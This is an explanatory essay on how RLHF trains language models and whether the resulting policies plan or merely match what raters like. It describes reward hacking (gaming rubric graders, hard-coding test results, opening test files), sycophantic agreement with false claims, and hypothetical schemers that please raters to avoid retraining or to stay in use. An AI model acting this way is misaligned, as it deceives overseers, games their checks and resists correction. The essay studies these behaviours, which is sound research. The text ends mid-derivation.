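# Does training on human approval make language models plan, or only match what raters like?

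## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers applied RLHF in 2017 to software agents playing Atari games, and the method became widely known with the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022. Models trained this way answer questions, decline some requests and often seem to be working towards a goal. Whether they really are depends on what the training does to the network.

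*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model. Two stages of ordinary training usually come before these. Most later work started from the recipe for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

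### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text, much of it from the web. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and some calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates in two sentences and stops. The base model's output fits its training objective, which, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, is different from following a user's instructions.

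The first correction is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. According to Lambert, this kind of fine-tuning uses the same loss function as the original training but applies it only to the answers, so the model learns to predict answers and not prompts. The fine-tuned model still predicts text, but of a much narrower kind.

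### From comparisons to a score

People can recognise a good answer faster than they can write one, so RLHF relies on people judging answers. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other.

These pairs train the reward model. It begins as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, but the developers replace the last layer, which would have given token probabilities, with one that gives a single number for a prompt and a finished answer together. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a prediction about a rater:

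P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a lead of 3 for A would give 95%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

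The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. A score therefore measures how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, not an absolute amount of approval. OpenAI had to choose a zero point, and set it so that the raters' own demonstrations score zero on average.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters whose choices were in the training data, and 69.6% for raters whose choices were not. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicts a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would. That accuracy is respectable, but the raters' disagreement also shows how noisy their choices are.

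A more serious problem is the gap between what raters approve of and what is good. Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model learns from approval and has no access to any true measure of quality, so an answer that misleads the rater receives the same reward as one that deserves its rating. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), more bluntly called the reward model "just a vibe check".

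### From a score to a change in the weights

In the last stage, the fine-tuned language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. InstructGPT's policy trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. For each prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Human judgement enters this stage only through the reward model.

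The quantity that the training tries to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and E stands for the average over many prompts and answers. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. For one answer the comparison is the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), that is, of how many times likelier the answer has become; the KL divergence is the average of this over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree completely. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times likelier loses 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3, from its score.

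Without a constraint like this, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Karpathy has observed that developers cannot run RLHF for very long before the policy finds ways to game the reward model. The objective also has an exact solution, and its form is relevant to how much information about the future a best-scoring policy would need.

In practice, training approaches that solution in small steps, usually policy-gradient updates. Lambert breaks such an update into two factors. One is the direction in which to move the weights to make a given token more probable, and the other is a number for how good the outcome was. If the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, and the scores relative to it are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update then makes each token of the first answer somewhat more probable after exactly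 the words that came before it. The second answer has no effect, and the tokens of the other two become less probable after the words that preceded them.

The simpler algorithms apply one score to every token in an answer. Suppose an answer that scores above average opens politely, gets a date wrong and ends with an excellent summary. Training then raises the probability of all three, giving each the same weight. Training can roughly separate the mistake from the good parts only over many answers, because if the reward model marks down wrong dates, they will appear more often in answers that score below average.

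InstructGPT used a finer method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains another network, the value function, to estimate from each point in an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. It then credits each token according to whether things went better or worse than that estimate. The estimate is literally a lookahead value, but it comes from a network that is separate from the language model and helps with training. A popular later algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops this network and compares several answers to the same prompt, much as in the example above.

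Training on human ratings can make an opening sentence more probable because the full answer scored well. The training procedure therefore takes the later parts of an answer into account, but only after they have been written. It does not follow that the model represents those parts when it writes the opening. It may have learned to do so, since that could raise its score, or it may only have learned openings that tend to lead to high-scoring answers.

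### Three networks and what each one does

The networks in this process differ in their inputs, their outputs and what their training rewards. They are easy to confuse, especially because they share nearly all of their architecture and often start from the same base model.

| | Takes in | Gives out | Training pushes it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Match existing text |
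| Reward model | A prompt and a finished answer | One number | Match raters' choices |
| Policy | A prompt and the answer so far | Probabilities for the next token, from which it writes | Score well while staying near the reference model |

The reward model predicts ratings but writes nothing that a user reads. The policy writes the text, and ratings explain why it came to produce that text rather than some other. People sometimes say that a chatbot "only predicts user ratings", which, taken literally, describes only the reward model. Even then, "user" is imprecise, because OpenAI's raters were contractors judging answers to prompts that mostly came from other people. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater may misjudge what the author of a prompt wanted.

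The opposite slogan, that a chatbot only predicts text, fits the base model but fits the policy less well. The policy's output still has the form of a prediction, a probability for each possible next token, but the reinforcement learning stage does not score those probabilities against the next token of an existing document. One could still describe the policy as predicting highly rated text, but that is a claim about what the training has done, and the form of the output does not establish it.

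The policy's input normally contains only the prompt and the text it has written so far, not its score. The reward model computes the score after the last token, and the score scales the update to the policy. The slightly changed network then receives the next prompt, with no record of the previous response or its score. So a policy could become very good at getting high scores without having any internal representation of a score, just as a plant population can adapt to a climate without any plant representing it.

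This shows that a policy doesn't need to represent the score in principle, but policies may still do so. A model trained on many texts about how companies train language models could guess that something is grading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The score's absence from the input is therefore not enough to tell whether a model represents it, and we need evidence about trained models.

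### Graders other than human raters

Much of that evidence comes from models whose graders were not people. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the main types of non-human grader: a reward model trained on human choices, a fixed rule that checks the final answer, and another language model acting as judge. The judge receives written instructions and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. Its instructions can mix objective criteria, such as a correct result, with subjective ones, such as clear reasoning.

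Scoring answers by fixed rules has changed practice the most. In his August 2024 remarks, Karpathy also said that nobody had convincingly shown what he regarded as real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because nobody knew how to give an objective reward for a summary or a joke. Developers largely avoided this problem by choosing tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert, whose group named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in autumn 2024, contrasts two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which a grader must score by weighing clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The other asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program gives 1 if the extracted answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. To score code, the program runs tests.

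OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent models trained this way. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and developers have since devoted a larger share of their computing to such training. Many of these training methods also drop the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model, so the objective given above does not describe everything now called reinforcement learning on language models.

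Developers still use human ratings to train language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's final round of training for R1 combined checkable tasks with reward models for general preferences. Some 2026 training methods train several specialist models, each in its own domain, and then transfer their skills to a single final model. One chatbot may therefore have been trained with several quite different kinds of grader, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced a given habit.

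The kind of grader matters because each has its own errors. A learned reward model is an approximation, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, warns that a policy finds exploitable flaws in it more easily than in a fixed check. A fixed check is exact but cannot assess most open-ended helpfulness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, identifies noise and disagreement among raters as the main difficulty with human feedback. On checkable tasks the signal is clean, but successes may be rare, and the difficulty is finding any answer that earns a reward. The two kinds of grader can overlap, since *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that a verifier can itself be a model, such as one that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

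An experiment at the data company Scale AI shows how much a result can depend on the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using an AI grader that followed a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A panel of three leading models from different families then judged the results. With a weak grader, scores rose a great deal in training, but the panel saw no matching improvement. Among other things, the models had learned to get full credit for a two-part criterion by satisfying only half of it. Stronger graders reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training.

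If gains do not always carry over from one AI judge to another, conclusions from automatic tests may not carry over to human approval either. A policy would also have to represent different things to aim at each. Passing tests depends on the program, and in some coding tasks the model can open the test file, whereas approval depends on a person's reaction, which the model can only infer. A policy that has learned to look for the test file therefore provides some evidence about reward-seeking, but does not show that it models the tastes of human raters. Similarly, a study of flattery does not show whether a model would look for the test file.

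Two questions about the policy remain. The first is whether it looks ahead, that is, whether it already represents later tokens, or how good the whole answer is likely to be, while it writes the early ones. The second is what it aims for if it does look ahead, which could be a sentence that ends well, a correct solution, a satisfied user, or a high score from the grader.

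## Four accounts of what the training produces

Researchers disagree about whether a trained policy aims at anything and, if so, what. Most of their positions fit one of four accounts. The policy may still be a text predictor that now predicts the kind of text raters score highly. It may be a collection of habits that training strengthened because they scored well. It may represent its grader and try to satisfy it. Or it may have some other goal and earn approval because approval helps it reach that goal. Any of these would explain a chatbot's excellent ratings, but they predict different behavior in situations that its training did not cover.

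### A predictor of highly rated text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a base model as a predictor of the world seen through a particular camera. The camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet, which is then scraped and filtered into training data. A prompt acts as a condition, and the model samples what would probably follow in a world where the prompt's words had occurred. If the prompt opens like a physics lecture, the most likely continuation is the rest of a physics lecture.

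According to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a model that still predicts text from the pretraining distribution, restricted to text that meets some condition, rather than an agent of some kind. A prompt can condition the model only on an exact sequence of words, whereas training on a reward might condition it on something looser, such as "some text that raters would like".

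The best argument for this hypothesis is that the policy begins as a predictor and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues proved that training with such a penalty approximates a Bayesian update of the original model, with the reward as the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if this result holds in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. They suspect that stopping training early has much the same effect, although the proof does not cover that case. The support is weaker for the many newer training methods that drop the penalty and train for much longer.

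Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain", and they describe two ways it could fail. First, web text is full of people with aims, so a good predictor needs some machinery for working out what such people would do next. RLHF might at first use that machinery to predict a very helpful person. But the reward depends only on the help, so training could remove the rest of the prediction and leave the goal-directed machinery in direct control of the output. Second, RLHF requires the weights to store the condition that a prompt would otherwise supply, and a full description of what raters like may be long. An agent with a simple goal, which works out as it goes along what will score well, could take up less space.

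Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't specify which condition the model has learned. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" as well as it fits "this is a very helpful AI". Hubinger and colleagues also consider a reward for images that raters find beautiful. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, whatever this particular rater finds beautiful, or the work of a sycophantic human who wants the rater's approval. The last possibility makes the account harder to test, because a pure predictor could behave just like an approval-seeker if it has learned to predict one.

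Some evidence also suggests that RLHF does more than add a condition. Trained models often show mode collapse, in which they repeatedly give one kind of answer that scores well and stop giving equally good alternatives. A Bayesian update would have kept the alternatives. The collapse may occur because pretraining and RLHF compare the model with humans in opposite directions. Pretraining penalises a model M for giving low probability to things that humans H do write, which corresponds to KL(H ‖ M). RLHF penalises it for writing things that humans would not approve of, which is closer to KL(M ‖ H). Suppose people give two answers to a question equally often and the model only ever gives one of them. The penalty for dropping the other answer is infinite under KL(H ‖ M) but only ln 2, about 0.69, under KL(M ‖ H).

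### Prompting with a high rating

One training method produces a conditioned predictor by design. Developers collect texts with human ratings, write each rating at the front of its text, and train a model to predict the next token. The model has to learn how text with a rating of 9 differs from text with a rating of 3. To get a good answer, the developers prompt it with a high rating and the start of an answer, and it continues as a text with that rating would. This kind of model is called a decision transformer. If a reward model supplies extra ratings, the training data can be nearly the same as for RLHF.

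The resulting models still differ in how varied their answers are. Suppose a base model answers a question plainly 50% of the time, wittily 30% of the time and ramblingly 20% of the time. Raters call 60% of the plain answers good, 50% of the witty ones and 10% of the rambling ones. Of all the base model's answers, 30% are plain and rated good, 15% are witty and rated good, and 2% are rambling and rated good. A model prompted with "good" should keep those proportions, giving 64% plain answers, 32% witty and 4% rambling. RLHF without a KL penalty would give plain answers every time, because they have the highest average score. A penalty restores some of the variety, and the two methods agree exactly for one particular choice of reward and penalty.

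RLHF trains something like an agent that chooses words likely to lead to high-scoring text. Training discourages the model from any variation that might lower its score. A rating-conditioned model is instead trained to match the distribution of highly rated text, and is penalised for leaving any of it out. This helps a user who wants several different suggestions.

It also lets developers choose how good an answer to ask for. They can request a score that good human writers regularly reach, which leaves less room for exploiting raters' biases than asking for the highest possible score. In *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of the same work also published as a post, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn that a careless user can also ask for a score far above any in the data. Learning the whole distribution is harder than learning one good answer, so performance tends to suffer.

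A rating-conditioned model clearly represents ratings, because every text it reads starts with one. But it doesn't pursue a high rating, since it will write badly if prompted with a low rating such as 2. So finding a representation of ratings inside a model is not enough to show that the model pursues high ones.

### Habits that scored well

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward mostly strengthens whatever computations came before it. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. Turner sees no reason why the robot would try to seize the button if it later learned that the button causes these changes. It has never acted on thoughts about the button, so training has never strengthened them.

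Turner disputes the argument that because training selects for high reward, it should eventually select for models that pursue reward. By the same reasoning, people should try to maximise the number of their genes, because evolution selected for genetic fitness, but they mostly do not. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

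Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but only if the learner tries everything, which real learners don't do. For example, a person who has never taken a drug has no habit of seeking it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Turner uses "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. A coding model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem does not clearly meet that definition, because it could be doing so from habit. Examples of reward hacking therefore do not refute Turner's claim, although people often cite them as if they did.

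Turner's argument is weakest in its assumption about what the learner knows at the start. Turner's robot knows nothing about buttons at first, whereas a language model has usually read about graders before it receives its first reward. The model can therefore think about the grader from the start, and if those thoughts help it earn reward, training will strengthen them like any others. In 2022 Turner noted that pretraining affects the argument in ways the essay had not analysed. Turner has since accepted this objection and now thinks models that pursue reward are more likely than they seemed then, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce them.

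### Aiming at the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn a good score. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in deployment, according to OpenAI, whose researchers did the work with the evaluation group Apollo Research. For example, a reward-seeking coding model might go to great lengths to pass certain unit tests, but if some cue convinced it that those tests no longer counted, it would put its effort elsewhere.

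This definition is broader than Turner's. It counts a model as reward-seeking even if the model infers what its grader wants and satisfies the grader by doing the task well. Such a model would be a reward optimiser in Turner's sense only if it kept choosing the reward when that conflicted with doing the task. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, and both could be right about the same model.

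Reward-seeking also comes in degrees and can depend on the situation. A model might follow rough rules about what satisfies users when it is in ordinary conversation, but reason explicitly about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that value it for what it brings.

The strongest argument for expecting training to produce a reward-seeker is that one strategy, finding out what the grader wants and supplying it, scores well in almost any kind of training task. Reward-seeking is also hard to train away. As long as the model guesses the grader's preferences correctly, it behaves just as the developers hoped, so there is no mistake to penalise. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong thing by adding training cases in which the wrong thing scores badly, but no such case exists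 for a model that pursues the score and can tell what scores well.

### Approval as a means

In the remaining account, the model has a goal unrelated to approval. It satisfies raters so that training will not change it or so that its developers will release it. Writers on AI safety call such a model a schemer, and Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have analysed the possibility at length. The hidden goal could be benign. For example, a model that cares about animals could give raters what they like to stop training from weakening that concern.

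The main argument is again about what a network has to store. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal because the network has to store what those preferences are. A model with a simple long-term goal can store only that goal and work out when needed that pleasing raters currently serves it. There are also a great many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would lead a model to the same good behaviour during training.

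Neither consideration is decisive. Counting goals is of little use unless we know which of them neural networks tend to learn. The account also requires the model to understand its own situation and care about what happens after the current conversation, and predicting the next token gives little direct incentive for either. Hubinger and colleagues consider the case for scheming substantially weaker for pure predictors than for models trained to satisfy people, which is one reason they worry about what RLHF adds.

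### Why high scores do not settle the matter

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explained in 2025 why such different accounts survive side by side. Their behavioural selection model describes a network as a mixture of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence what it does. Training cannot see these patterns. It sees behaviour, and it strengthens the patterns that produced behaviour with a high score. For a coding model the chain of causes might run like this:

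action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → more influence on later behaviour → whatever that influence brings about

A pattern can aim at any link in the chain. A fitness-seeker aims at its own influence or at something just before it, such as reward. A schemer aims at something further down the chain, which it can reach only if it keeps its influence. A kludge is a bundle of narrow motives and rules aimed at earlier links, such as one motive for passing tests and another for sounding polite. If all three are competent, they score equally well.

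The motives that developers want often score slightly worse. A model that follows its instructions scores lower whenever breaking them would earn more reward. The motive to follow instructions may still win out if it was more common at the start, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates why. In its model, the push that training gives a pattern equals the pattern's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 20% of attempts come from a motive to help the user and 10% from a motive to please the grader, and these all succeed, while the other 70% fail. Successes earn 1 and failures 0, so the average is 0.3. The helping motive gets a push of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the grader motive gets 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The helping motive's lead grows, although the two earn the same reward.

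Geodesic, a research group, simulated patterns that behaved identically in training but differently outside it. The training curves were the same regardless of the starting mixture, but only the run that began with more of the well-behaved pattern behaved well outside training. Starting with more of the well-behaved pattern offers less protection when the patterns earn different rewards. In another simulation, an honest method solved 80% of tasks and a cheat solved all of them. If cheating was rare at the start, the model learned the honest method first, but switched to cheating with enough further training. Geodesic presents these simulations as aids to intuition, and they do not show that large language models learn this way.

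Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay by Mallen, argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also expect its close relatives. One model might want reward over a whole episode. Another might care only about the return on its current action, that is, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end, so the first two kinds of model behave alike. A third kind has the goal of staying in use and would give up reward for it. Developers could try to tell these apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward. A simple reward-seeker should accept even though this reveals its goal, and a model with the goal of staying in use should decline. The test works only if the model treats the offer as real, and training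 against bad results could teach it not to.

The behavioural selection model has gaps that its authors acknowledge. Developers test models and retrain them if they dislike the results, so reward alone does not decide which patterns survive. Many models probably finish training without trying a cheat that would have been rewarded, and their behaviour then stays closer to that of the base model. Developers also shape motives with written principles and examples, which fits awkwardly into an account based on reward. Mallen has since described reflection as the most important omission, because a model that deliberates about its aims may change them, and this could matter more than selection. The behavioural selection model is therefore more useful for explaining why good scores are weak evidence about motives than for predicting which motive a given model will have.

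### Does varied training favour thinking about reward?

Modern training covers many kinds of task, and several writers suspect that this variety makes models more likely to learn the habit of working out what the checker will reward. Training reinforces a geometry trick only on geometry problems, whereas it could reinforce this habit on every task that has a checker. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, but added that varied training selects just as strongly for doing each of the rewarded tasks.

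*Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) models this suspicion mathematically. In each attempt at a task, the language model either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with use, and improvement in one environment carries over in part to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it takes over once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this requires. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line, so in these equations a large enough variety of environments can make up for even a very small initial tendency to reason about reward.

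The result assumes that getting better at the task itself does not help the attempts that reason about reward, and that every attempt belongs to exactly one of the two classes. Meinke says these assumptions may be unrealistic. A commenter on the post objected that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The commenter added that if reasoning about reward works only by drawing on ordinary skill, practicing that skill further may be more useful. A kludge of a few narrower motives might also do nearly as well as a general one if developers use only a handful of grader types. Meinke proposes measuring the advantage and the carry-over in small language models. Until someone does, the argument is a reason to look for reward-seeking in models with broad training, but not much reason to assume it.

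### Planning is a separate matter

None of these accounts settles whether a model looks ahead. A predictor could look ahead, and a reward-seeker could act without doing so, though people tend to picture the opposite.

Hubinger and colleagues expect base models to contain machinery for long-term planning, because the models predict text written by people, and people plan. For example, a proof by contradiction opens by supposing the opposite of what it sets out to show, so to predict that opening well, a model may need some idea of where the proof is going. They also expect an ideal predictor to be myopic, in that it chooses each token only because it is the best prediction available, not to make later tokens easier to predict or to steer the text towards a goal of its own.

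A reward-seeker can be short-sighted. It may believe that graders like bullet points and use them wherever it can, without considering how the answer will end. Mallen notes that most of the reasoning behind such a choice can be done once and stored. The stored rule differs from a plain habit because it depends on a belief. If the model came to believe that graders disliked bullet points, it would stop using them, while a habit would continue until training gradually removed it.

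Another comment on Meinke's post explicitly distinguishes whether an AI plans from whether it treats its reward process as something it can influence. The commenter imagines an AI that earns reward for a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. If the AI had foresight, it might plan to force the user into endless exercise, but even without foresight it might apply a little pressure by chance, earn more reward, and drift towards the same result over many rounds of training. In both cases, it could do this without tampering with the reward process. An AI could also learn to tamper with its own score without planning to, if it did so by chance and training reinforced it.

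### One false claim, four explanations

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for help with a speech that says so. The chatbot calls it a wonderful detail and writes the speech. Assume that the model has the fact right and answers correctly on a quiz, so ignorance does not explain its reply.

If the chatbot is a conditioned predictor, it continues the conversation the way a highly rated text would. In the texts that raters liked, a warm reply often followed a confident request, so the correction was a less likely next sentence, although the chatbot could have produced it. It would have given the correction if the prompt had resembled an astronomy textbook. How often the chatbot flatters depends on which condition it has learned. "A helpful expert is answering" would produce less flattery than "someone eager to please is answering".

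According to the habit account, raters scored replies higher when they opened with agreement, and each update made such openings slightly more likely after confident claims. The network contains the habit and perhaps the fact about the Wall, but it does not need to contain any information about raters.

A reward-seeking chatbot agrees with the user because it expects the conversation to be scored by someone who enjoys agreement and will not look anything up. If it expected a fact-checker, it would correct the user instead.

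A chatbot with another goal might also agree with the user to win approval, but it would want approval because developers retrain models that annoy people, and retraining could change what it cares about. Like the reward-seeker, it would correct the user if it learned that its developers were trying to catch flattery. It would behave differently from the reward-seeker only when approval stopped being useful to it.

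In each case, the chatbot could have planned the whole speech before writing the first word or worked it out one sentence at a time, and the finished speech might be identical.

### Where the accounts come apart

To separate these accounts, researchers have to change something about the grader and watch what the model does. Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards by training it on invented documents. Another option is to remove the grader, but the model has to believe that nobody is scoring it, because a reward-seeker that suspects a hidden test will carry on as before. Even if it is convinced, its behavior is hard to predict. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it was tracking is then undefined, while Redwood Research thinks it may well act as though it were still in training.

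A third option is steering, or subtracting a direction that represents the grader from the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that doing this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is hard to explain if the model has only learned habits that make no use of the grader. Steering results can be hard to interpret, however. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that, in a chess test that allowed cheating, steering a model away from the idea of automated grading made it much more likely to play fairly, but strong steering also often changed how the model understood the game.

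The predictions below assume that a model fits only one of the four accounts. A real model may combine several, and a conditioned predictor that has learned to predict an approval-seeker would match the predictions in the reward-seeking row instead of those in its own.

| Account | The model's beliefs about the grader change | The model is convinced that no grader is present | Researchers suppress its representations of the grader |
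|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned predictor | Little change, since the learned condition stays the same | It goes on writing text of the highly rated kind | Little change, unless the condition itself refers to a grader |
| Learned habits | No change until further training alters the habits | The habits continue wherever the situation resembles training | Little change |
| Reward-seeking | Behaviour moves towards whatever the model now believes scores well | Uncertain: it may act as if still in training, or lose its guide | Behaviour shifts and scores fall, most of all where success depends on guessing what the grader wants |
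| Another goal, with approval as a means | Behaviour moves in the same way, as long as approval still serves the goal | It stops working for approval and pursues the goal directly | It works less for approval, and the other goal may show more openly |

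## What the best-scoring policy must know about the future

The standard RLHF objective, the reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. To match it and get the best possible result, a policy must choose every token according to how the rest of the answer is likely to score. This requirement applies whichever of the four accounts describes what goes on inside the policy, and the mathematics doesn't specify how a network would meet it.

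### The exact solution

Take a single prompt x. Writing out the KL penalty and collecting terms turns the objective into

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

where

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the right-hand side, the policy π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π_opt.

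The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Suppose the reference model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a tactful one 10% of the time, and the blunt answer earns a reward of 0 and the tactful one a reward of 1. The optimal policy gives the tactful answer 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.25. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, so does the optimal policy, however high the reward. Few answers are strictly impossible for a language model, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

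Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this solution follows from the objective, not the training algorithm. PPO and GRPO approach the same distribution in different ways, as long as developers keep the penalty.

### The reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the measure of how strongly the evidence favours each answer, and the optimum as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. When β = 1, the optimum is then exactly the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

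The same holds for the earlier example of plain, witty and rambling answers. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating and β is 1, the optimal policy produces the same mix of answers as the model prompted with "good", and 64% of them are plain. At β = 0.1 that share rises to 91%, because the factor exp(r/β) is then the tenth power of the chance of a good rating. A Bayesian would reach the same figure after learning that ten independent raters had all called the answer good, so a small β makes the policy behave as though it had far more evidence than one rating provides.

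Scores from an ordinary reward model also fit this reading. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. At β = 1, the best-scoring policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A instead of B by these odds. If the reference model writes the two equally often and raters prefer A 73% of the time, the best-scoring policy writes A in 73% of the cases where it writes either one.

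Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the best policy would lose its variety even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Methods that match a target distribution without maximising a reward also get comparable results. They conclude that the recipe succeeds because of the penalty, and that calling the recipe reinforcement learning only redescribes it.

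This is a good argument about the target of training, but a trained network may not reach that target. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can fail on its own. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak says that RLHF amounts to conditioning "in the limit", and distinguishes this claim from the stronger RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which is about policies as developers actually train them.

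### From whole answers to single tokens

The optimum assigns probabilities to whole answers, but a policy writes one token at a time. The optimum's probability for a given next token is the total probability of all answers that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all answers that begin with the text so far. It therefore depends on every way the answer could continue after that token.

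Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, carry out this conversion and arrive at the soft Bellman equation, a known result in reinforcement learning. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s + a the text with that token added. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a)

V(s) = β · ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π_opt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

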